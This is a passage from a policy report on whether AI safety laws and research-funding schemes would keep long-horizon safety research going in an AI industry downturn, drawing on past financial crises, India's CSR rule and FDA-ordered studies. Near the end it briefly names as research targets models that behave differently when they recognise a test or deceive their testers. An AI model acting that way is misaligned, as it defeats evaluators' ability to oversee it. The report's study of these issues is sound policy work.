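But the order of events is just as consistent with other explanations. The most obvious is competition, which Anthropic had warned about in 2025. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and SB 53 does not change that because it does not require anyone to pause. A pledge to pause also becomes harder to keep as models get closer to the point at which it would apply, and that would have been true in February 2026 even without SB 53. Showing that SB 53 was the cause would require evidence from inside the company or a comparison with a similar developer that the law did not cover. Such a developer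 is hard to find because SB 53 covers large developers as a group.

If the law did cause the change, that would show that mandates can weaken voluntary promises, which may be a serious harm if those promises would have restrained a developer more than the law does. This harm is separate from displacement in the sense used here, because dropping a pledge does not move researchers or computers from alignment work to testing.

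OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project suggests that compliance may sometimes take little away from other work. If OpenAI is right that its existing practices already met SB 53, its staff ran much the same tests as before and wrote an extra document about them. But compliance may take little of researchers' time because it changes little. If a developer had to do everything in its framework, that work might compete with research after all.

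SB 53's revenue threshold could eventually provide a better test. If companies reported their safety staff by function, researchers could compare a developer that had just crossed the threshold with one just below it to see whether the newly covered developer's long-horizon research grew more slowly. Few developers are near the threshold, so one company's change of strategy could outweigh any effect of the law. The comparison would still be more informative than the dates on policy documents, especially if it covered a downturn.

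## Would the laws themselves survive a downturn?

A legal mandate protects safety work only while it is in effect and officials enforce it. A developer that cannot afford to comply could ask politicians to change the law. Politicians may listen to an industry in trouble because they don't want to lose its jobs and tax revenue. But the industry may have less influence than when it was rich.

### Relief or stricter rules?

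Governments often help struggling industries. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities, partly through more than 20 programmes that Congress created. Ramzanali (2026) describes that rescue in *After the AI Crash*, a paper for a policy group at Vanderbilt University, and says companies have started to raise the idea of another one for AI.

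Relaxing a safety law costs a government much less than a rescue, at least at first. California would have a particular reason to consider it, because the Los Angeles Times reported that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. After a crash, the state would want to stop developers from cutting jobs or leaving, and postponing a duty in SB 53 would cost it almost nothing.

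Ramzanali instead wants Congress to refuse a bailout, prosecute fraud and create an agency to regulate AI and digital markets. A crash could make this easier, because companies short of cash have less to spend on lobbying and politicians gain less by defending them. But he warns that rushed lawmakers tend to shelve broad reforms that take time to write, so he urges them to start debating now.

A crash could also weaken public support for safety laws. SB 53 is mainly about harm from very capable models. If investors decided the technology was oversold, many voters might stop worrying about it.

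How governments respond may depend on how far the damage spreads. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust confined to the AI industry, like the dot-com bust that began in 2000, from an economy-wide crash like that of 2008. If only AI companies suffered, most voters would have little reason to want relief for them. In an economy-wide crash, governments would be desperate for growth, and an industry that promised it could seek major concessions.

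### What followed the crashes of 2000 and 2008

The Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000 and then lost 80 per cent of its value, but falling prices alone did not produce a major new law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a regulator for auditors.

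Congress approved a rescue fund for banks in October 2008, then tightened supervision of them in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. AI developers could likewise get help in the first year of a downturn and a tougher law in the second or third. A law that late would do little for safety teams, because most of the layoffs would probably happen in the first year.

Congress partly reversed Dodd-Frank in May 2018, when the economy was growing. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the act's enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Memories of the crisis had faded, and banks could afford to lobby. Laws are therefore also at risk when the economy is growing, and the risk may even be greater then than in a downturn.

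Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank each dealt with what people blamed for the crisis before it. If too much borrowing for data centres caused an AI crash, Congress would probably pass laws about borrowing. Ramzanali's proposals fit this pattern. They include measures on opaque debt, companies that invest in their own customers, and the separation of AI businesses from data centres. None of his eight headings concerns testing models for dangerous abilities, although the new agency he proposes could do this.

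A smaller shock in November 2026 produced a similar response. The chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after a scandal led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump lobbied the board to reinstate him, and it did so 11 days after he resigned. That same month, members of both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip exports, which were at the centre of the scandal. Political help for the company therefore coincided with pressure for stricter law, though one company's troubles are not an industry downturn.

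A downturn that followed a serious accident would be better for safety laws. If people blamed a model for the damage, lawmakers would have a reason to strengthen the requirements for testing and incident reporting.

### Four ways a mandate can weaken

| Route | What happens | Speed | Can a budget planner see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature removes the duty | Usually months | Yes, because bills and votes are public |
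| Delay | The duty stays in the law but starts later | Usually months | Yes, and the new date is known |
| Override | A higher law, such as a federal statute or the Constitution, displaces the duty | Months or years | Partly: bills are public, but court rulings are hard to predict |
| Non-enforcement | Officials stop checking or suing | Can be immediate | Often not |

The quickest way to weaken a law is to stop enforcing it, because that needs no vote. Enforcement can also stop for lack of money. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Federal Reserve funds. In late 2025 the bureau announced that it would stop requesting the money, on the theory that the Federal Reserve had become "unprofitable". Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), a law firm's weekly summary, reports that by the end of September 2026 a federal court had held that the bureau's director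 must request it. Congress had not changed the bureau's duties, but it took a lawsuit of about nine months to settle whether the bureau would keep requesting its budget.

However, a developer cannot safely assume that a law will stay unenforced, because a new attorney general might sue over breaches that the previous one ignored. A cautious company therefore has some reason to keep complying, though less if it doubts it will survive long enough to be sued.

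Delay is easier to plan for and probably easier for politicians to defend, since they can say the law is still in place. The EU chose delay in 2026, when a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The package did not postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026 as planned.

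The postponed EU duties had not yet begun, while developers of general-purpose models had been under theirs for a year. Companies and officials have less to undo when a duty has never applied. By that reasoning, Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, are easier to postpone than California's existing framework duty. A delay can also become permanent. US regulators repeatedly postponed one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements for small public companies, and Congress exempted those companies in 2010.

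### The campaign against state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have concentrated on preemption, in which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. They made their main attempts while the industry was booming, so those attempts do not depend on a downturn.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. A state whose own revenue had collapsed might find that threat harder to resist.

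According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the department created the task force in January 2026 and planned to argue that state laws were illegal, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations. Creating the task force did not cancel any state law. Congress passed a statute to stop states from regulating airline prices, but the executive branch is trying to restrain state AI laws by itself, through litigation and coordination, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026).

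In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

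In November the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the earlier group's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Many of the task force's stated aims concern crime and misuse by foreign states, but it will also coordinate the department's related civil lawsuits.

A state can back down before a court rules on its law. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the change, but a developer budgeting for compliance with the old law had very little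 warning.

The case is a limited guide to what might happen to SB 53. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection, partly because it allowed some discrimination to promote diversity, and SB 53 has no such clause. But according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), two of xAI's arguments were that the disclosure duties compelled it to speak and that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders. A developer could try the first argument against any duty to publish a safety framework, and the second against New York or Illinois if it built its models elsewhere.

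The White House has also tried to stop laws before they pass. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the bill back.

So far, political pressure has not stopped states from regulating AI. New York and Illinois both passed or completed their laws after the executive order. Crowell & Moring reported that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 not to preempt state laws. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won six more governorships in November. That probably makes state repeals less likely for now. We can't infer from any of this how states would behave if their largest AI companies were laying people off.

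### What would federal rules replace?

The technology industry publicly argues for one national set of rules. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he told a panel in December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach", and argued that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

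CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. A government short of tax revenue might find the figure attractive, but an AI crash would also be a reason to doubt the assumptions about adoption.

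Congress has considered versions of preemption that would affect safety work very differently. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. A downturn could begin and end within those three years, so the states might have had no enforceable frontier law throughout it.

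However, the draft would have replaced them with federal duties. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, describes audits of large developers twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. It also describes transparency, incident-reporting and whistleblower rules much like those of the states. Such an override might have increased the work required by law. If that happened while a developer's budget was shrinking, it could have left less money for research that no law requires.

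Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover risk transparency and incident reporting, but only Illinois requires outside audits. The word "new" could be read to mean that existing laws would survive, and developers and states would probably go to court over that reading.

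The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Breaking the rules on such orders would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the larger penalty applies to emergency orders, so it would do little to protect routine testing from a budget cut.

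A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". If the final law kept such a test, a developer that cut research and development far enough in a downturn might no longer be covered, much as a developer can leave SB 53's main duties by losing revenue.

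On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the clause on state laws to "floor preemption". The federal rules would become a minimum, and any state law that protected people more would stand. Someone would have to decide which state laws met that test. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but two frameworks that differ in ten places are harder to rank. Developers could still end up with several sets of rules, which the industry wants to avoid.

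Whether Congress will pass any of this is hard to judge. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes when Lau and colleagues wrote. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, while most bills need 60 votes there, and their majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House, and he has proposed federal safety requirements with independent checks and fines. A weaker federal law that displaced the state ones therefore looks less likely than it did in June 2026.

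### Cutting in anticipation

A law can become less protective before anyone changes it. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on a required activity. In a downturn, the activity is worth $6 million to the company and avoids an expected sanction of $5 million. These benefits total $11 million, which exceeds the cost (V + S > C), so the developer keeps the activity.

Now suppose managers think there is a probability p that the law will lapse before it can lead to a penalty. They keep the activity only if

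6 + 5(1 − p) > 10

which means p must be below 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected sanction falls to $3.5 million and the activity no longer pays, even though the law is still in force. If officials can punish old breaches after a law changes, p is lower than the chance of the change itself.

A public bill can therefore weaken a mandate even if it never passes, especially for work that has not started. A developer that expects Congress to act in 2027 might postpone hiring the staff it needs for Illinois's first audit, because recruiting them later would be cheaper than dismissing them. A developer that already has a team has a reason to keep it until the final vote, because of the cost of rebuilding it.

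### What several jurisdictions add

Having three state laws protects well against a change of mind in one state. If each law had a one-in-five chance of lapsing during a downturn, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8 per cent.

The chances are not independent, because one federal statute could displace all three. If that had a 15 per cent chance of happening, the risk of losing every state law would be at least 15 per cent, however many states had copied California. European law adds more, since Congress cannot repeal it. If the EU separately had a one-in-five chance of suspending its duties, the chance of a federal override and an EU suspension together would be 3 per cent. (These figures are only illustrative, and a worldwide downturn could push Washington and Brussels towards relief at the same time.)

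| Change | What would still bind a large developer that operates in all four places |
|---|---|
| California repeals SB 53 | New York's duties from January 2027, Illinois's framework and audits from January 2028, and the EU's rules |
| Congress overrides all three state laws without replacing them | The EU's rules and general state laws |
| Congress sets a floor | The federal rules, any stricter state rules, and the EU's rules |
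| The EU suspends its duties for the most capable models | The three state laws |

If California's law alone fell, developers would lose few duties after January 2027, because New York's framework rules are at least as demanding. Whistleblowers would lose more, because New York's act does not cover them and Illinois's protections might not apply to an employee who works in San Francisco. California's general whistleblower law would remain, but unlike SB 53, it does not require developers to run an anonymous channel for safety complaints.

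Even if none of the three state laws survived, the EU's rules would still protect some safety staff in the United States, because a developer that sells the same model in both places has to evaluate it and secure its weights for the EU. This protection depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. A developer short of money could release a new model only in the United States and postpone the European launch until it could afford the full assessment.

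General state laws would survive most of the federal proposals. California's suit against OpenAI rests on such laws, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve them. A company that broke a published safety promise might still face a claim that it misled the public. But these laws do not require companies to make such promises, and prosecutors usually use them after something has gone wrong.

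## Could a law protect long-horizon research directly?

Existing laws barely cover research on future models. Even Measure 8.2 of the EU's Code, which mentions staff and money, covers only the risks from a signatory's own models. To protect long-horizon research, a legislature would need a different kind of law, which could set a minimum budget, order particular studies, tax developers to pay for research elsewhere, or set public money aside. Governments have tried versions of all of these in other fields, and some were in place during a recession.

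### Setting a minimum budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. If this appeal became law, it would be a spending floor, a rule that sets a minimum amount or share of money for a purpose.

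If at least one-third of R&D spending must go to safety, a developer must spend at least $1 on safety research for every $2 it spends on other R&D. A developer that cut $2 million from other R&D could cut $1 million from safety research and still comply.

Other spending floors work differently. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year through 2028 and $5 billion a year after that. The law initially requires it to spend $100 million a year on long-horizon research. The table shows the minimum in later years, in millions of dollars, if the developer never spends more than required.

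| What sets the minimum | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the same year's revenue | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% of average revenue in the three preceding years | 100 | 100 | 83 | 67 | 50 |
| 90% of the previous year's spending | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 |
| 100% of the previous year's spending | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A floor tied to current revenue falls in the first year of the slump, when most layoffs would probably happen. A floor tied to the three-year average stays level that year and then falls in steps, which would give a research group time to finish a project. But it also recovers slowly. If revenue returned to $10 billion in 2033, the minimum that year would still be $50 million.

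A floor based on past spending gives the firmest protection, but if revenue halves, the developer has to spend 2 per cent of it on the research instead of 1 per cent. The floor has very little effect in a boom, because the developer would still have to spend only $100 million if revenue doubled to $20 billion.

### Heavy spenders in India

India's Companies Act of 2013 required firms above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over three years on causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they had not. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined what happened when the rule took effect in the 2015 fiscal year.

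Complete figures were available for 55 of the 100 largest firms. Forty-five had been spending less than 2 per cent of profit, and they raised their average from about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent. The other ten had been spending 2 per cent or more, and they cut their average from about 2.7 to 2.2 per cent. Total spending rose from 30.6 billion rupees to 35.6 billion, even though those ten firms cut theirs by 3.4 billion.

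Ten firms is a very small group, and there was no comparison group because the law covered every large firm. The ten might have had an unusually generous year before the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at firms that had been spending between 1 and 2 per cent, also more than the typical firm. If high spending tended to fall back by itself, these firms should have cut too, but they spent more. After the law took effect, many firms spent almost exactly 2 per cent.

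This pattern would be a problem for AI safety, where a few developers may do most of the valuable work. In the 2024 mapping of company research, Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers. Suppose one developer spends 10 per cent of its R&D budget on long-horizon research and three equally large rivals spend 1 per cent each. If a 5 per cent floor led all four to spend 5 per cent, total spending on long-horizon research would rise by more than half, but the only group with much experience would have its budget for that research halved.

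The Indian floor gives no protection at a company that is losing money, because it is set at 2 per cent of profit. AI developers can have very large revenues and no profit, so a floor for them would have to be tied to something else.

### Special education after 2008

A US federal law that sets a floor on special-education spending was in force during the recession that began in 2008. It generally requires school districts that accept special-education grants to spend at least as much on pupils with disabilities as they did the year before. In 2011, school administrators estimated that 10 per cent of districts would be unable to do so that year and 15 per cent the next (Education Week, 2011).

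Far fewer districts missed the minimum than the administrators had feared. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, states reported that less than 1 per cent of districts did so in 2012–13 (*More Flexible Spending Requirement Could Mitigate Unintended Consequences While Protecting Services*, 2015).

The spending floor only partly explains why districts maintained their spending. Special education was getting more expensive, so districts could often match the previous year's spending without trying. Each pupil also has a legal right to the services in an individual plan, and parents can challenge a district that fails to provide them. District officials often told GAO that they budgeted from these plans and treated the floor as secondary. A disability advocate disagreed and said the money available often determines what goes into the plans.

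Nobody has a comparable right to long-horizon research. If a developer closed its alignment theory group, nobody could take it to a hearing as a parent can, so a floor would have to work without hearings to support it.

The states had a similar duty, but they could ask the federal government for a waiver. Disability Scoop's *Feds Ease Special Education Funding Rules* reports that seven states asked during the recession and five succeeded, while others cut spending without permission. According to Education Week, South Carolina got permission to cut about $20 million for 2008–09 and about $31 million of the $67 million it wanted for 2009–10. The federal Education Department refused its request to cut $75 million for 2010–11.

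The penalty for districts also had a weakness for a time. If a district spends too little, its state has to repay the shortfall, or the district's federal grant if that is smaller. In 2011 federal officials said that a district that spent too little one year would only have to match that lower amount the next. If a district had to spend $10 million and spent $8 million, the state would repay $2 million once, but the district could save $2 million every year after that. The Education Department reversed its position after disability advocates objected (Disability Scoop, *Feds Put Brakes On Special Education Cutbacks*). A floor on AI research spending would also have to stay at the required level after a developer fell short.

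A spending floor can do harm even when it prevents cuts. Some school district officials told GAO that they avoided pilot projects because a temporary rise in spending would permanently raise the minimum they had to spend. One Texas district decided not to expand a sports programme for children with disabilities for this reason. A New Jersey district missed its minimum after it saved money by sharing a special-education director with a neighbour.

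Both problems would be worse in research, which is largely made up of pilot projects. If a developer already spending $100 million a year added a speculative project costing $30 million a year, it would have to keep spending $130 million a year even after the project failed. A developer that automated some of its experiments would have to spend the savings on something else.

The floor also shifted cuts to other pupils. GAO questioned 87 districts that had expected trouble. Half cut general education at least once between 2011–12 and 2013–14, and 22 at least partly blamed the special-education minimum. Most other federal school programmes set their floor at 90 per cent of the previous year's spending and allow a waiver if a district's finances collapse. Such a floor would suit a struggling developer better, though repeated 10 per cent cuts add up, as the table shows.

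### Counting chips instead of dollars

A floor could also apply to computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses this pledge and a newer proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research.

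A minimum set as a share of computing power holds up better in a downturn than one set as a share of revenue. A developer whose sales halve still has its chips, at least until it sells them or its leases end, so 5 per cent of them can run as many experiments as before. If customers are using less, the chips may even be idle. But a computing minimum does not cover salaries. It would help interpretability researchers who need to run large models and do almost nothing for alignment theorists, who mostly need time.

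Gan's paper presents a theoretical model of a single developer that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. The model does not include a downturn, and its numbers depend on assumed risks, but one result is relevant to the timing of a floor. In the model, safety research should get a larger share relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. If that is right, a developer that stopped its safety research for three years and spent the same money later would not fully make up the loss.

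### Ordering a particular study

A regulator could require a developer to answer a specific question rather than spend a set amount on research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug and require the company to carry out further studies, for example to investigate a serious risk or to test the drug in children. The company agrees to a timetable and reports its progress every year.

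An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model on condition that the developer find out within two years why the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The regulator could then penalise the developer for failing to do this research, which the EU's Code encourages only indirectly.

Companies do many of the studies that the FDA requires, but often late. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 70 per cent of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 as on schedule. That figure overstates companies' performance because it includes studies that are not yet due to begin. The studies that the FDA ordered in fiscal year 2018 are more informative. Six to seven years later, companies had completed 35 per cent of them to the agency's satisfaction, and 24 per cent were late. The FDA had released companies from another 20 per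 cent because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had withdrawn the drug.

Companies also promise some studies in writing without a legal duty to do them. By the same date, they had completed 69 of the 100 they promised in 2018. Companies probably agree most readily to easy studies, and many of the required ones involve children, which can take much longer to arrange, so this figure doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than orders.

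Researchers have argued about the FDA's record for years. One group found that, after five to six years, companies had completed 54 per cent of studies dating from 2009 and 2010 and had not started 20 per cent. According to RAPS, a professional society for people in regulation, FDA officials replied that the analysis mixed required studies with promised ones and did not account for justifiable delays. The agency counted 88 per cent of required studies as on schedule in 2015. A more favourable later analysis, also covered by RAPS, found that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials by the end of 2023, though they published the results of safety trials less often than those of trials testing whether a drug worked.

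An order is clearly strong in one respect during a downturn, because the duty does not shrink when revenue halves. But the developer would be more likely to fall behind, and it would have a sympathetic excuse. Under the main provision for safety studies, a drug company that misses its timetable has not broken the law if it shows "good cause". A regulator would have to decide in advance whether a shortage of money counts. The developer might also withdraw the model, as drug companies sometimes do with their drugs, and ask to be released from the study.

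Orders fit research on deception and some interpretability work much better than alignment theory. A drug trial has a protocol, a set of patients and a date for the final report. A study of why one model deceives its testers, or a test of an interpretability tool, could have something similar. But research on how to supervise models more capable than people has no such protocol, and a regulator could hardly fine a developer for failing to find a method. The developer could meet its deadlines with a competent report that didn't answer the question.

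### A levy for research elsewhere

A levy takes money from the industry and gives it to researchers. Brazil has required electricity companies to pay for research since 2000. Under Law 9,991, generators and transmission companies must put at least 1 per cent of their net operating revenue into R&D. The rate for distributors was 0.5 per cent until the end of 2022 and 0.75 per cent from 2023. Generators that use only certain renewable sources or cogeneration are exempt. Consumers ultimately pay through their electricity bills.

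The scheme raises about 2 billion reais a year, according to Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU. Part of the money goes to the energy ministry, part to a national science fund, and the companies spend the rest themselves under the electricity regulator's supervision. The first two parts work as a levy and the third as a spending floor.

Showing that the scheme raises money is much easier than showing that it funds good research. The TCU warned that dividing the money among three systems risked fragmented management. Its auditors found that the regulator had no computer system to manage the research programme, and that the ministry and the science fund had no systematic check on what companies had paid in. If officials struggle to track the payments, they are unlikely to know much about the quality of the results. Lacerda's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of the technological development program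 of the Brazilian Electricity Sector*, used patents to investigate whether the companies' projects met the industry's technical needs or were only a response to regulatory risk.

The Brazilian scheme has also moved towards short-term work. A 2015 amendment directed companies to give priority to practical results such as better products and processes. A later revision widened the eligible spending to include innovations closer to market and added measures of impact, according to *PROPDI*, a policy summary by the International Energy Agency. This shift may be sensible for electricity, but it would defeat the purpose of a law meant to protect long-horizon AI research, since developers already pay for work that helps their next product.

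A levy on revenue shrinks in a downturn just as a revenue-based floor does, but the fund that receives the money can save some of it. Suppose a levy of 0.1 per cent on an industry with $60 billion in revenue raises $60 million a year. If the fund gives out $40 million a year and saves the rest, it has $100 million in reserve after five years. If revenue then halves, the levy raises $30 million a year. The fund can keep its grants at $40 million for ten years by drawing $10 million a year from its reserve, even without interest.

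Gan also mentions a tax on the chips used for AI. A developer can stop buying new chips long before it stops selling its services, so in a slump this tax would probably raise less than a levy on revenue, and the fund would need a larger reserve.

Politicians may also divert the money to other uses. In 2021 a Brazilian law redirected part of the research funds to reduce the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic for electricity users. Lowering bills in a pandemic is easy to defend, and in an AI crash there would be plenty of equally sympathetic uses for a research fund's $100 million.

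### Public money, and money set aside early

A government can spend more in a recession, when companies cannot. The U.S. Congress did this quickly for special education, but the increase lasted only one year. Federal grants rose from $10.9 billion in 2008 to $22.8 billion in 2009 as part of the economic stimulus, then fell to $11.5 billion in 2010, according to GAO.

Some of that money replaced local spending. The law let a district cut its own special-education budget by up to half of any increase in its federal grant, provided it used the savings for education. The Advocacy Institute, a disability-rights group, gives the example of a district that received $150,000 and had to spend $800,000 of its own. If the grant doubled, the district could cut its own spending by $75,000. Education Week (2010) reported that at least 44 per cent of districts planned such reductions. An AI developer looking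 for savings could likewise close its alignment group on the grounds that the government was now paying for that research, and no law would stop it.

California's proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, depends on the legislature funding it in the annual budget. SB 53 sets up a consortium to develop a framework for the cluster, according to AGORA's summary. CalCompute could be valuable to university researchers, who cannot afford experiments on the scale of a large developer's. But an AI crash would reduce the state's tax revenue, leaving less money for the cluster just as developers were cutting their own research.

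An endowment avoids this problem if somebody pays into it before the downturn. A law could require a developer that raises a very large sum from investors to put a small share of it into an independent fund. One per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion round would have been $650 million, enough to spend $65 million a year for ten years even without investment returns.

A developer in financial trouble cannot save money by cutting an endowment that it already funded when capital was easy to raise. If the law kept the fund legally separate, the fund would also survive the developer's bankruptcy.

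The trustees could still lose money by investing in AI companies, whose shares would fall in the downturn the fund was meant to cover, so government bonds would be a better choice. A developer that appointed the trustees could steer grants away from awkward questions. Legislators could take money from an endowment as they could from a levy, though this would be harder if the law gave the money outright to a private charity.

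An endowment or a levy would not save a developer's own research team, but it could fund jobs elsewhere for the people the developer dismissed, and there would be less competition to hire them in a slump. It could not easily provide access to the newest models. An interpretability researcher who moved to a university would have to work on openly available models unless the law also required developers to grant access. The EU's Code requires such access only for assessing a model's risks.

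### What counts as safety research?

A developer can also meet a spending floor by relabeling work it already does. Suppose it spends $6 billion on R&D and counts $300 million of that as safety research, and a new law requires it to spend a third of its R&D budget, or $2 billion, on safety research. It could comply without hiring any alignment researchers by relabeling $1.2 billion of work on training models with human feedback, $300 million of security and $200 million of misuse monitoring.

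Each of these labels would have some basis. Training with human feedback makes models both safer and more useful to customers. Gan observes that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than measuring computing power. A cloud provider can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but not why. Even readers with no stake in the answer disagree about purpose. In Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, for example, the two language models gave conflicting classifications.

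India's experience suggests that companies do shift spending between categories. Dharmapala and Khanna found that firms became less likely to report any advertising once the law covered them, though the result was not statistically significant among smaller firms. They may have replaced some advertising with good works that also improved their image. The Indian rules are meant to prevent this by excluding anything a company would have done in the normal course of business. In AI, that test could unfairly penalize a developer that had always funded interpretability, because it might be unable to count that work while a rival that started last month could.

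A regulator could use a list of approved subjects, ask independent experts to review a sample of projects, or count only research that the developer publishes. Requiring publication is probably the most useful option, since other researchers could then judge the work and build on it. But it would exclude some findings too dangerous to release, such as new ways to defeat safeguards. The regulator would also have to work out what each project cost, because readers can't tell from a paper whether the research cost $50,000 or $5 million.

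A floor tied to past spending would need a consistent definition of long-horizon research from year to year. A developer gains by using a narrow definition in the first year, which keeps the floor low, and a broader one later, when it wants to cut. To keep the comparison consistent, an auditor would have to apply each new definition to the old accounts as well.

Studies ordered by a regulator depend less on the distinction between safety research and product work. The regulator chooses the question, so it doesn't matter whether the answer also improves the product, but someone still has to judge the quality of the answer.

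A levy that goes to an outside fund depends least on how a developer's research is classified. The developer pays according to its revenue, which accountants already measure, so nobody has to decide which of its research counts as safety work. The fund must still decide which applications are about safety, and applicants have a reason to describe their favourite projects as safety research. But a grant committee can refuse a proposal before any money is spent, while a regulator enforcing a minimum level of safety research has to dispute a developer's description of work that the developer's own staff planned and carried out.

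### The case against any such law

The most obvious objection is cost. When India announced its rule, the market value of firms just above the profit threshold fell by 2.6 to 3.3 per cent relative to firms just below it, according to Dharmapala and Khanna. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) estimated an average fall of 4.1 per cent. India's rule required firms to spend 2 per cent of profit, and a third of an AI developer's R&D budget is a much larger demand. A strict floor could push a weak developer into bankruptcy, which would end its safety research.

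More money may not buy much more research, at least at first. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so if a law suddenly required developers to double their spending, some of the extra money would go to higher salaries. A Texas school official told GAO that a district could meet its spending minimum by giving special-education staff a 3 per cent raise and cutting services by the same amount. This objection is weaker in a slump, when the aim is to keep existing researchers employed rather than find new ones.

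Legislators also do not know which research will matter. A partial answer from Gan's model is to commit a constant share of computing power to safety research before anyone knows how well it works. This has little downside in the cases Gan tested, unless the safety work also advances capability, which it often does. An order for a specific study, however, requires the regulator to choose the subject. A regulator that had chosen in 2022 might have spent years paying for research on weaknesses that later models no longer had.

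A legal order, or a timetable agreed with an official, may require researchers to finish work on a bad idea that they could drop after a month if they chose their own problems. Under the multitask model, a similar danger could arise within a research group if officials reward papers and milestones.

This is a strong argument against requiring long-horizon research, but a weaker one against funding it. A fund could support good researchers for five or ten years and let them choose what to work on. Most of them would have less freedom at a developer that was running out of cash. But the fund's managers would have little to show politicians for several years. Brazilian legislators responded to a research levy by asking for practical results, and politicians would probably ask the same of an AI fund in the first year that money was short.
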